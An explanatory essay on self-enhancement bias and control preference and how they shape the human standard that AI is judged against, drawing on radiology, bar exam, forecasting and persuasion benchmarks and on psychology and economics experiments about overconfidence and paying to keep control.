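# Self-enhancement bias and the human standard AI is judged against

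## Which human is AI compared with?

Self-enhancement is people's tendency to see themselves more favourably than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often by asking people to rate their own driving, teaching or intelligence against other people's. It matters for AI because people usually judge an AI system by comparing it with a human. If they overrate human performance, including their own, they may reject systems that would do better than the people they prefer. Whether they do depends a good deal on which human they have in mind.

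*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on a set of 50 difficult scans. Radiology trainees had scored 45% on the same scans, and board-certified radiologists 83%. The title compares the model with the trainees, but a title saying that it scored 32 points below the board-certified radiologists would have been just as accurate.

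The human scores came from the group's earlier paper, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), in which four board-certified radiologists and four trainees tried to name the single most specific diagnosis for each X-ray, CT or MRI image. An exact match earned a full point and a partly correct answer earned half a point. Eight people are a small sample of a profession. The 95% confidence interval for the trainees ran from 39% to 52%, which includes Gemini's 51%, so "surpasses" is a strong word for that run. Three more runs, with the model set to reason at length, averaged 57%, a clearer lead over the trainees. The radiologists' interval started at 75%, so the same doubt doesn't apply to their lead over the model.

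That lead has since shrunk, at least in raw accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers the 2026 version of the test, which had 200 cases and 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on raw accuracy. But the new test's main score deducts points for confident mistakes and none for "I don't know". On that score, the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758. Comparing AI with humans therefore requires choosing a measure of performance as well as a human.

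### Five human comparators

A human comparator is the human performance, real or imagined, that people compare an AI system with. A human baseline, such as either of the two radiology scores, is a comparator that researchers have measured by giving people the same test as the AI. The five comparators that matter most here are oneself, the average person, a typical expert, the best expert, and an ideal careful person who is never tired, distracted or in a hurry. An AI system can outperform some of these and not others, so whether it is "better than humans" depends on the comparator.

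The average test-taker and the typical expert are easy to mix up, because many people who take exams for experts are not experts yet. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score in the top 10% of test-takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that a chart for a February sitting in Illinois puts the score near the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February failed it the July before. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among July test-takers, the 62nd among people sitting the exam for the first time, and the 48th among those who passed (a table in the paper has the 45th). On the essays alone, GPT-4 did better than only about 15% of those who passed.

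The model is the same in each of these comparisons. Martínez estimated the percentiles for first-timers and for those who passed by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, because the exam's administrators publish no percentiles. Someone who has just passed the bar is a beginner, so none of these percentiles shows how GPT-4 compares at legal work with a lawyer who has practiced for twenty years.

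For a while, AI systems were better at forecasting than the public but worse than the best human forecasters. ForecastBench is a running test in which AI models and people assign probabilities to future events. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081. The public's median forecast had fallen from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in a year.

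Half of the test's questions came from prediction markets. For these, GPT-4.5's prompt included the market's forecast, and the model's answers correlated with those forecasts at 0.994, so it was mostly repeating numbers that human traders had produced.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs the test, had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compared the AI systems with an extrapolation from two-year-old predictions. It warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

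Even "the average person" has to be defined. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions, and scores depend on how few actions a player uses compared with a human baseline. The baseline on each level was originally the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it was changed to the median player because one lucky run could set a baseline that nobody else had a fair chance of reaching. Together with a second adjustment to the scoring, this change raised the results by only about half a percentage point.

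The new baseline still overstates how well the public plays, because it is the median among players who completed the level. In one of the published games, only two of fourteen players reached the end, so the baseline for the last level is based on those two. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model still used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, in a configuration that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

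In persuasion, too, AI still comes out ahead when it is compared with more skilled humans. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000. The conditions of the contest mattered more than the choice of human. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI if it was limited to human response speed and message length.

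All these tests measure people other than the person reading the results. A reader may instead compare AI with themselves or with an ideal careful person. Nobody can test an ideal person, so the reader has to imagine the score. People could test themselves, but they mostly rely on an impression of their own ability, which self-enhancement can inflate.

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, makes this case about driverless cars in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, arguing that nearly all drivers think they are above average and that "we measure the safety of new technology against an idealized version of ourselves". The idea is plausible and states the popular form of the thesis well, but it conflates two standards of comparison. The idealised self could be a driver's mistaken belief about how they drive, or it could be a picture of how a person ought to drive, which the driver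 knows they fall short of. Showing drivers their own record might correct the mistaken belief, but it would not change the ideal.

### Overrating oneself and wanting control

Self-enhancement can affect two separate judgments. Overestimation is believing that one performs better than one does. Overplacement, also called illusory superiority or the better-than-average effect, is believing that one ranks higher among other people than one does. The size of overplacement varies with the task.

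Overestimation and overplacement often go together, but they need not. Suppose everyone gets 10% of cases wrong. Someone who thinks that they and everybody else get 5% wrong is overestimating without overplacing. Someone who is right about their own 10%, but thinks other people get 15% wrong, is overplacing without overestimating. The difference will matter below. ("Self-enhancement bias" is also a term for the tendency of language models to favour their own outputs when they grade text, which is a different matter.)

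Control preference means wanting to make a decision oneself, regardless of whether one expects to decide better. A person can think the machine is the better driver and still want to drive. The control premium is the expected payoff that the person gives up to keep control, and experimenters have measured it.

Algorithm aversion is choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, whatever the reason. Slotkin ties it to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a human when both make the same mistake. Overestimation and a preference for control are other possible reasons.

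### A simple rule for accepting AI

A simple rule puts these pieces in one place. A person accepts the AI when its perceived performance is at least the perceived performance of the comparator, plus a control premium, plus any extra margin the person demands of machines:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{AI}} \;\geq\; \hat{P}_{\text{human}} + c + m$$

Here $c$ is the control premium, $m$ is the extra margin, and the hats mark beliefs. The person's choice depends on how good they think the AI and the human are. How good the two really are affects the choice only to the extent that the person knows it.

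The table uses invented numbers. Each person in it errs in 10% of cases and the AI errs in 7%, so each person is right 90% of the time and the AI 93%. Everyone knows the AI's true error rate and is choosing between the AI and their own judgment.

| Person | Believed own accuracy | Control premium | Extra margin for machines | Accuracy the AI must reach | Choice at 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has accurate beliefs, wants only accuracy | 90% | 0 | 0 | 90% | Accepts |
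| Believes they err in 5% of cases | 95% | 0 | 0 | 95% | Refuses |
| Has accurate beliefs, values control | 90% | 4 points | 0 | 94% | Refuses |
| Has accurate beliefs, wants more from machines | 90% | 0 | 4 points | 94% | Refuses |
| Believes they err in 8%, values control a little | 92% | 1.5 points | 0 | 93.5% | Refuses |

Only two of the four people are wrong about anything, although all four look algorithm-averse in the last column and each ends up with three more errors per hundred cases than the AI would have made. The person who believes they err in 5% of cases is losing accuracy without knowing it, and would presumably change their mind on seeing their own record. The person who values control already knows the AI is more accurate, so telling them again won't help. Anyone who values control more than three percentage points of accuracy will refuse this AI even with accurate beliefs.

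The extra margin is harder to judge. It could just be prejudice against machines, but Slotkin points out that forgiveness requires someone who could have acted differently and can take responsibility, and there is often no such person after a machine's error. People who care about this have a reason to want fewer errors from a machine than from a doctor or driver, whatever they think of their own abilities.

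The person in the bottom row is probably the most realistic, and their refusal is the hardest to blame on one cause, because it takes both the two-point overestimate and the control premium to produce it. The overestimate alone would leave the bar at 92% and the control premium alone would leave it at 91.5%, and they would accept the AI in either case. If an experiment corrected this person's self-image and they then accepted the AI, it would have found a real effect of overestimation, but control would still have contributed to the original refusal.

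The table uses a 10% error rate for everyone, but in practice 10% would be an average. Some people would err in only 5% of cases, and they would be right to refuse the AI in the second row. Self-confidence is a bias only when it exceeds a person's actual performance, so a researcher needs to measure both to establish bias.

The control premium applies only when people choose between an AI and themselves. A patient choosing between a radiologist and an AI gives up the decision either way, so a wish to decide for oneself cannot explain why the patient would pick a radiologist who performs worse than the AI.

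The patient's case also shows a weakness in the thesis. Self-enhancement bias distorts how people see themselves, but most of the standards they set for AI are based on somebody else, such as a doctor, other drivers or people in general. Suppose the person who believes they err in 5% of cases also believes, correctly, that others err in 10%. They would not let an AI that is right in 93% of cases take over their own decisions, because they think they are right in 95%. But they would let it take over everybody else's, provided they demand no extra margin from machines. So a person can have a badly inflated view of themselves and still judge AI against an accurate human standard.

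Overplacement can lower the standard for AI. Someone who thinks other people err in 15% of cases should be content with an AI that errs in 14%, even if the people it would replace actually err less often than the AI.

So self-enhancement can distort the standard for humans in general only if something further happens. People might use themselves as the stand-in for "a human" when they judge a machine, or their good opinion of themselves might extend to their profession or to all humans. Evidence is needed to show whether either happens, and how much of people's resistance to AI it explains after accounting for their wish for control and their extra demands on machines.

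## How far people overrate themselves

The best-known evidence that people rank themselves too highly against others comes from drivers. In a study published in 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked groups of people in the United States and Sweden to estimate where they ranked among the drivers in the room, from the bottom tenth to the top tenth. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the safer half of their group and 93% in the more skilled half. Among the Swedes, 77% and 69% did. The groups were small, with 35 to 45 people each, and each person rated either safety or skill, not both.

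*We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated Svenson's study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On Svenson's scale, which has no "average" option, 93% put themselves in the top half for safety and 91% for skill. When Koppel and colleagues added that option, the share who rated their skill above average fell to 78%, while 15% chose average and 7% below average.

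Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 291 samples from 124 articles, covering about 965,000 people. On average, people rated themselves above the average person by 0.78 standard deviations of the gap between the two ratings (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If those gaps are normally distributed, about 78% of people rate themselves above average. Adjusting for the chance that journals publish mainly positive results lowered the estimate to 0.72, and the strictest adjustment they tried lowered it to 0.50.

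The effect varied widely. It was 0.89 for personality traits such as kindness but 0.51 for abilities. AI systems compete with people mainly on abilities, so 0.51 is the more relevant number here. It is also less certain, because the harshest adjustment for publication bias cuts it to 0.09. In seven samples, people rated themselves on both easy and hard abilities. The effect was 1.10 for the easy ones and −0.52 for the hard ones, so people on average thought they were worse than average at difficult things. The predicted effect fell somewhat with age, from 0.88 at age 20 to 0.44 at age 70. It hardly differed between men and women, or between students and everybody else.

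These numbers don't measure how wrong people are, because some of the people who rate themselves above average really are. Zell and colleagues wanted to know how people see themselves next to an average person, so they left out studies that compared people's guesses about their rank on a particular test with their actual scores.

### Why people rate themselves highly

The most familiar explanation is that people want to think well of themselves. In one experiment that Zell and colleagues describe, people who had just received negative feedback about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who had not. In another, the experimenters gave "the average person" the same ratings that participants had earlier given themselves, and participants still rated themselves higher.

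Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, tried to strengthen this motive by telling some participants that a quiz was an intelligence test and that intelligent people tend to earn more and live longer. They told the others that it was a set of maths and logic puzzles. Participants then chose whether to bet on their own rank, and the two groups bet on themselves equally often. The group that expected an intelligence test did worse on it, with 16.6 right answers out of 20 against 18. The betting result is a single null result from 129 people, all of whom had answered an advertisement headed "Test yourself", so perhaps they already cared about their scores.

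Another explanation, which doesn't involve vanity, is that people may think mostly about themselves when they compare themselves with others. This would explain why they overplace themselves on easy abilities like riding a bicycle, forgetting that nearly everybody rides well, and underplace themselves on hard ones like juggling, forgetting that hardly anyone can juggle. It also fits the finding that the effect shrinks when researchers ask people how the average person compares with them. But the effect doesn't disappear when people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, which should make it harder to forget the others.

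People may also mean different things by the same skill. If one driver thinks good driving is patience and another thinks it is quick reactions, each may be the better driver by their own definition. David Dunning and colleagues found in 1989 that the better-than-average effect is larger for traits that people can define as they like. If private definitions explain most of the effect, people could rate themselves highly without being wrong about anything a researcher could check. A comparison with AI usually fixes the definition, for example as crashes per mile or correct diagnoses, but a driver who is proud of their patience may have no opinion about their crash rate.

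Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, proposed that people know less about others than about themselves. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 questions right on a quiz, but the quiz is so easy that everyone gets 9. A person who has just taken it can tell that it went well but not exactly how well, so they guess a score between what they expected and what they got, say 8. They know even less about how others did, so they stay closer to their original expectation and guess that everyone else got 7. They underestimate their own score but still believe they did better than everyone else.

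On a quiz so hard that everyone gets 1, the same reasoning gives a guess of 2 for oneself and 3 for others. Now the person overestimates their own score and thinks they did worse than everyone else. In symbols, let $\mu$ be the score that people expected, $x$ the score they got, and $a$ and $b$ the weights they put on the new evidence when they guess their own score and other people's, with $0 < b < a < 1$. Then:

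$$\text{overestimation} = (1-a)(\mu - x), \qquad \text{overplacement} = (a-b)(x-\mu)$$

In this simplified model, when a task is harder than expected, people overestimate their own performance but underrate themselves relative to others. When it is easier than expected, they do the reverse. Moore and Healy found the same pattern in their experiments with difficult and easy tasks.

This makes it harder to use Svenson's drivers to explain resistance to AI. A person choosing between an AI and themselves needs to judge how well they perform, and their rank among other people is irrelevant to that choice. If driving is an easy task, Moore and Healy's account predicts that drivers will rank themselves too high but, if anything, underestimate how well they drive. On difficult tasks like the radiology exam, it predicts that people will overestimate their performance, though a doctor might well believe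 that colleagues would do better.

### How most people can correctly say they are above average

If nine out of ten drivers have never had a crash and the tenth has had five, the mean is 0.5 crashes per driver, and the nine are better than the mean. None of them is better than the median driver, who has had no crashes. So "most people can't be better than average" is true only if "average" means the median, or if the distribution is roughly symmetrical.

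Svenson avoided this problem by asking for ranks, since at most half of a group can be in its top half. Many other studies ask people to compare themselves with "the average person". Zell and colleagues found an effect size of 0.91 in studies that asked for this comparison directly and 0.62 in those that asked for percentiles. Skewed distributions may explain some of that difference.

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, made an objection that applies to ranks too. People who are unsure how good they are can reason perfectly and still mostly conclude that they are probably in the top half. An earlier version of the argument, by Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, starts with three equally large groups of drivers whose chances of causing a crash in some period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows at first which group they belong to. Then everybody drives, and 60% of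 them don't crash. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, each of these drivers should work out their chance of being in the safest third as

$$P(\text{safest} \mid \text{no crash}) = \frac{\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{5} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{5}} = \frac{5}{9}$$

The 60% of drivers who have not crashed believe, correctly given what they know, that they are more likely than not to be in the safest third, with a probability of 5/9. The 40% who crashed know that they aren't in it. The average probability across all drivers is 60% × 5/9, or exactly one third, which matches the share of drivers who are actually in that group.

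The example still works if every group has some chance of crashing. If the chances for the three groups are 47/80, 45/80 and 4/80, then 60% of drivers again don't crash, and each of them should think they have a 76/144, or about 53%, chance of being in the safest third. Actual crashes are much rarer, so a clean record is weaker evidence. It gives a large majority of drivers a reason to think they are slightly better than average, but little reason to be sure.

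This explanation has a limit. If 60% of people each believe they have a 50% chance of being in the top 30%, and they are right about their chances, they will fill every place in the top 30%. If more than 60% believe it, some of them must be wrong. In general, if a fraction $x$ of people put a probability of at least $q$ on being in the top $y$, they can all be rational only if $qx \leq y$. For the top half, this rules out almost nothing, because almost everyone could rationally believe they have slightly more than a 50% chance of being there.

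Jin and Okui (2018), in *Testing for Overconfidence Statistically*, applied these limits to Svenson's data. The table gives their version of his results alongside the answers Koppel and colleagues collected on the same scale. The table is based on the assumption that people who tick a box think they have at least an even chance of being that good or better.

| Sample | People | In the top half | In the top 30% (limit 60%) | In the top 20% (limit 40%) |
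|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svenson, US, safety | 40 | 88% | 83% | 60% |
| Svenson, Sweden, safety | 35 | 77% | 51% | 23% |
| Svenson, US, skill | 41 | 93% | 59% | 46% |
| Svenson, Sweden, skill | 45 | 69% | 40% | 16% |
| Koppel and colleagues, US, safety | 413 | 93% | 71% | 47% |
| Koppel and colleagues, US, skill | 405 | 91% | 61% | 35% |

Only the American safety ratings in Svenson's study clearly exceed the limits. Jin and Okui found that the 46% of Americans who placed themselves in the top 20% for skill could be a chance result, because only 41 people answered, and the Swedish answers are all within the limits. The famous finding that 93% of Americans called themselves more skilled than the median driver is therefore very weak evidence that people overrate themselves.

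The replication has ten times as many people per question, and its results show the same split between safety and skill. The share of people who put their safety in the top 30% is 71%, more than four standard errors above the limit, while the skill ratings are almost exactly at it. So American drivers probably overplace themselves on safety. However, Koppel's participants compared themselves with all drivers in their state, and people who fill in online surveys might really be safer than the rest.

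The assumption about the boxes is also open to doubt. Benoît, Dubra and Moore give the example of someone who has never taken an IQ test and believes there is a 45% chance that their IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. This person could say they are above the median of 100, because they think there is a 55% chance that they are, or below it, because their expected IQ is 97.

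### Experiments that checked beliefs against scores

Benoît, Dubra and Moore ran two experiments to avoid these problems. In the first, participants saw sample questions for an easy quiz, then chose whether to try to win $10 by betting on their rank or by drawing a poker chip from a bag with known odds. When the draw offered a 50% chance of winning, 74% preferred to bet that they would finish in the top half, and 64% still did when the chance was 60%. Of the whole group, 52% preferred betting on a top 30% finish to a 50% draw. All of these shares are within the limits for rational people.

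Then the participants took the quiz, and their scores showed an error that the bets alone could not have shown. If those who bet on finishing in the top 30% had judged their chances correctly, at least half of them should have made it, but only 33% did. A gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time in a rational group.

In the second experiment, 74 students estimated the probability that they would finish in the top half. Since exactly half of them would, the average answer should have been 50% (or up to 52%, because the form accepted only even numbers). The actual average was 67%, at least 15 points too high. This is the cleanest evidence of overplacement in this literature.

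Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Benoît and colleagues, Merkle and Weber in 2011 and Burks and colleagues in 2013 also ran proper tests and found overplacement, while Clark and Friesen in 2008, and Moore and Healy in their own experiments, did not find it. Benoît and colleagues used two easy quizzes because earlier researchers had found that most people rate themselves above average on easy tasks. Their results don't show that people overplace themselves on hard tasks, and Moore and Healy's results suggest that people underplace themselves on those.

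### Are the least skilled the most overconfident?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of logic, grammar and humour averaged the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They proposed that people need much the same skill to recognise good work as to produce it, so those who lack the skill can't tell that they lack it. This became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

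Critics replied that statistics alone would produce most of this pattern. People's estimates of their abilities track their performance only loosely. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses with an average correlation of 0.29. If people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and their guess rises by 0.3 points for each point of true rank, then the bottom quarter (average true rank 12.5) will place themselves at about the 54th percentile and the top quarter (average true rank 87.5) at about the 76th. The bottom group looks very overconfident and the top group looks modest, even though the unskilled follow the same rule as everyone else. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that this effect, regression toward the mean, together with the general tendency to rate oneself above average, explains most of what Kruger and Dunning saw.

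Whether the overconfidence is an artefact depends on why the correlation is low. If the test is unreliable, some people in the bottom quarter scored below their ability and are right to rate themselves above their score. If the test is reliable and people don't know how good they are, those at the bottom do overrate themselves, even if they are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else.

In Benoît and colleagues' second experiment, people took a five-question practice quiz before the main one. The researchers could sort them by practice score and then look at how they did later, so bad luck on the practice quiz can't explain a poor result on the main one.

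| Practice score | People | Average stated chance of top half | Share who finished in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

Only seven people scored below 3. Benoît and colleagues read these figures as support for Kruger and Dunning, since the weaker students were overconfident and the best were exactly right. But all three groups gave nearly the same answer. It looks as if almost everyone said "about 70%", which happened to be true of the best students. The critics would expect a result close to this.

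The dispute over causes may not matter much for choices about AI. The worst performers have the most to gain from an accurate AI, but under either explanation they would be about as confident in their own judgment as the best performers.

### Other cultures and experts

Most of this research comes from Western countries. Across their whole collection, Zell and colleagues found no significant difference between samples from East Asia and those from countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, but those samples differ in many other ways. In 11 comparisons that tested both groups in the same study, the effect was 0.98 for Westerners and 0.40 for East Asians.

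The gap depended on the trait. The figures were 1.20 and 0.41 for individualistic traits such as independence, but 0.96 and 1.03, no real difference, for collectivistic traits such as loyalty. Only three samples allowed this comparison. People seem to rate themselves highest on whatever their culture values, which fits Moore and Healy's account less well than the idea that people want to think well of themselves. American findings about drivers also may not apply in Japan, South Korea or Sweden.

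Expertise doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. In a 1977 survey of teaching staff at the University of Nebraska, 94% rated themselves as above-average teachers. That could be rational for the reasons above, but 68% put themselves in the top quarter, and those reasons can explain at most 50%. People can also define "good teaching" for themselves.

Golf is a better example because golfers' beliefs can be checked against a record. Collins mentions in *Overconfident about overconfidence* that professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, when the true average is closer to 55%. That error matters more for AI than the ranks Svenson's drivers gave themselves, because it concerns the golfers' own performance rather than how they compare with others.

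### What a study has to measure

To show that people overrate themselves, a study needs to measure both their performance and their opinion of it, on a task where everyone agrees what counts as success. A researcher could ask radiologists how many of 50 scans they expect to get right and how many they expect their colleagues to get right, then count how many each radiologist did get right. The first answer would reveal any overestimation, and the two together would reveal any overplacement. If the researcher asks about rank, the question should be how likely people think they are to finish in the top half, not where they would place themselves on a scale. The researcher can then check whether the answers average 50%, and whether people who say 80% finish in the top half 80% of the time. Finding out whether the weakest performers are the most overconfident also requires a second test, so that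 people aren't sorted and judged by the same scores.

Betting money is meant to encourage people to answer honestly, and Zell and colleagues take people's willingness to bet on themselves as a sign that they believe what they say. But the incentives can be weak. In Benoît and colleagues' second experiment, a student who overstated their chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, a loss some students might accept to look confident.

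People may also bet on themselves for reasons other than confidence, a problem that better pay would reduce but not remove. A person who turns down the poker chip may think they have a good chance of finishing in the top half, or they may prefer a prize that depends on their own effort rather than on a draw from a bag. Benoît and colleagues acknowledge that people like to be in control and may bet on themselves even when they think the odds are poor. If an experiment records only which bet people choose, that preference will look like overconfidence.

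## Why people pay to keep control

Researchers have tried to measure how much of people's liking for bets on themselves is a wish for control and how much is overconfidence.

Control preference is also easy to confuse with the illusion of control, which is the false belief that one can influence an outcome that depends on chance. Someone under the illusion might want to pick their own lottery numbers because they think those numbers are more likely to win, while someone with a control preference might want to pick them even though they know it doesn't improve their odds.

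### The illusion of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the idea in 1975. She found that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who were given one at random. She took this as a sign that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out other reasons to keep a chosen ticket. Langer's tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. They may also have expected to regret giving up a winning ticket more if they had picked it themselves.

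Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found almost no sign of the illusion of control. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or got three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. Those who picked rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 5.45. In another, people could stake up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups staked 21 cents on average.

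Choosing occasionally seemed to raise people's confidence, but Klusowski and colleagues trace this to beliefs people already held. Suppose a few people think the middle ticket of three is lucky. If they can choose, they take it and say they will probably win. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, most of them get a different one and don't say this. The choosers are then more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change what anyone believed about the tickets.

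*Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) also found no illusion of control. Its 331 participants earned 10 cents for each box they collected out of 100, but lost everything if one of those boxes held the bomb. Some participants rolled the dice that placed the bomb. Others clicked on every box themselves instead of stopping an automatic count. Neither group took more risks or thought they were more likely to win. Filippin and Crosetto suggest that the illusion may disappear when real money is at stake, since psychologists who found it often hadn't paid people for their choices. But Klusowski and colleagues found no illusion even in simple ratings that nobody was paid to get right, so money is probably not the whole explanation.

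Two older experiments that Filippin and Crosetto describe suggest that people can want control without believing it gives them better odds. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy found in 2010 that 68% of people preferred to roll a die themselves when this was free, but only 9% did when it cost 5% of their money. In a 2011 experiment by Li, fewer than 5% of people thought control would improve their chances, even among those who chose it.

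### What people pay to bet on themselves

Few people will pay much to roll a die themselves, but people seem to pay more for control when their own skill is involved. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, though by their own estimates of the odds this was the better choice in only 56.4%. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control.

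Participants' estimates separate the control premium from overconfidence. Participants saw each question for 15 seconds, then stated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. To encourage honest estimates, the payment depended on a random percentage drawn by the computer. If the percentage was higher than the stated chance, the participant got a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning $20. Otherwise, they won $20 if the answer to the question was right. A participant who overstated the chance could therefore miss a lottery ticket with better odds.

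Participants learned about the bets only after they had given their estimates. Each bet paid $20 or nothing, so anyone who wanted only money would choose the one they thought more likely to pay, however they felt about risk. Someone who gave themselves a 50% chance and their partner 60%, but still bet on themselves, was choosing the worse bet by their own estimates. Overconfidence can't explain that choice, because the 50% estimate already includes any overconfidence.

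An earlier draft with the same title, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), separates the effect of overconfidence from the desire for control. People with accurate beliefs would have bet on themselves half the time. Based on their stated beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves 56.3% of the time, but they did so 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence therefore explains about six points of the excess, and the desire for control explains between three and four.

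In the draft, the 64.9% comes from a separate group of 22 people who never stated any probabilities. If the published 64.9% is the same number, the published 8.5-point gap compares one group's choices with other people's beliefs. Owens and colleagues think people hesitate to take an obviously worse bet when the probabilities are on the screen, which would make the smaller gap an underestimate. They may be right, but the difference between the groups could also be chance (p = 0.07).

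The range of 8% to 15% comes from two ways of estimating each person's limit. Suppose someone bet on themselves when their chances were 10 points worse than their partner's, but not when they were 20 points worse. Owens and colleagues put that person's limit at the midpoint, 15 points. Using midpoints for everyone gives an average premium of $1.19, but this assigns a premium to some people who never took a worse bet. Counting those people as zero lowers the average to $0.62.

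By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule had no control premium. Eighteen were willing to give up about $3 on average to bet on themselves, and six were willing to pay to bet on their partner. "The average participant" is therefore slightly misleading, since most people paid nothing and about a quarter paid a lot.

When the two bets' chances of winning were within 10 percentage points of each other, people bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% their beliefs implied. When the gap was more than 20 points, nearly everyone took the better bet. If people treat AI the same way, their preference for control will affect their choices most when an AI system is only a little more accurate than they are.

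Another possible explanation is that people know less about a stranger's chances than their own and dislike the uncertainty. Owens and colleagues gave 26 participants much more information about their partner, including a practice score and how many earlier participants had answered the question correctly. The overall gap between choices and beliefs almost vanished in this group, but the average individual premium went up. Owens and colleagues attribute the near-disappearance of the gap to a few people who kept betting on their partner. With so few participants, it is hard to rule out that uncertainty plays some part.

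### Paying to make the choice oneself

In the quiz experiment, people answered their own questions whichever bet they chose, so they were deciding only whose answer would earn them money. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked people whether they wanted to hand over the decision itself to algorithmic advisers.

In one experiment, fifty people spent 120 rounds choosing between pairs of coloured shapes. In half of the rounds the right shape won £10, and in the other half the wrong one lost £10. They tried to work out what made a shape win, but the results were random, so everyone was right half the time. In the next 120 rounds, they could either choose for themselves or let an algorithm choose, after seeing its success rate and its fee. People used the algorithm in only 29% of these rounds, although it was the better option in half of them. They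 chose for themselves in about 47% of the rounds where the algorithm was the better option, and used the algorithm in about 5% of the rounds where it was the worse one.

Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, so they were slightly overconfident. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues adjusted for this by using each person's own estimate, which lowered the average control premium from £3.15 to £2.50 for gains and from £4.18 to £3.53 for losses. These are large amounts when £10 is at stake. Participants actually lost less, about £0.70 a round, because many of the algorithms they turned down were only slightly better value than choosing for themselves, or were worse.

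The adjustment relies on a single estimate that people gave at the end. Someone who thinks they are right 57% of the time overall may feel sure about some pairs of shapes and clueless about others, and keep only the choices they feel sure about. The adjustment would count both this overconfidence and a plain dislike of paying fees as a wish for control.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz avoided the problem of overconfidence in a 2014 experiment where success didn't depend on skill. Participants stated the terms on which they would be equally happy to decide or to let someone else decide. Later, they priced the two gambles these terms implied, with no decision attached. Anyone who cared only about money should have priced both the same. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux describe the result as evidence that the Swiss participants placed an economically meaningful value on deciding for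 themselves, though the experiment didn't establish why. In another experiment, Korting found an average premium of 9% to 32% above what the decision was worth in money.

### How a taste for control can look like overconfidence

If people will pay to bet on themselves, experiments that use bets to measure confidence will overstate it. Owens and colleagues use a 2005 experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini as an example. In one version, 63% of participants voted to be paid if they beat the median score on a test rather than if they won a 50-50 lottery. The 13 points above 50% looked like overconfidence. But if the desire for control accounts for 34% to 58% of such an excess, as the 2012 draft estimates, overconfidence explains only 5.5 to 8.6 of those points.

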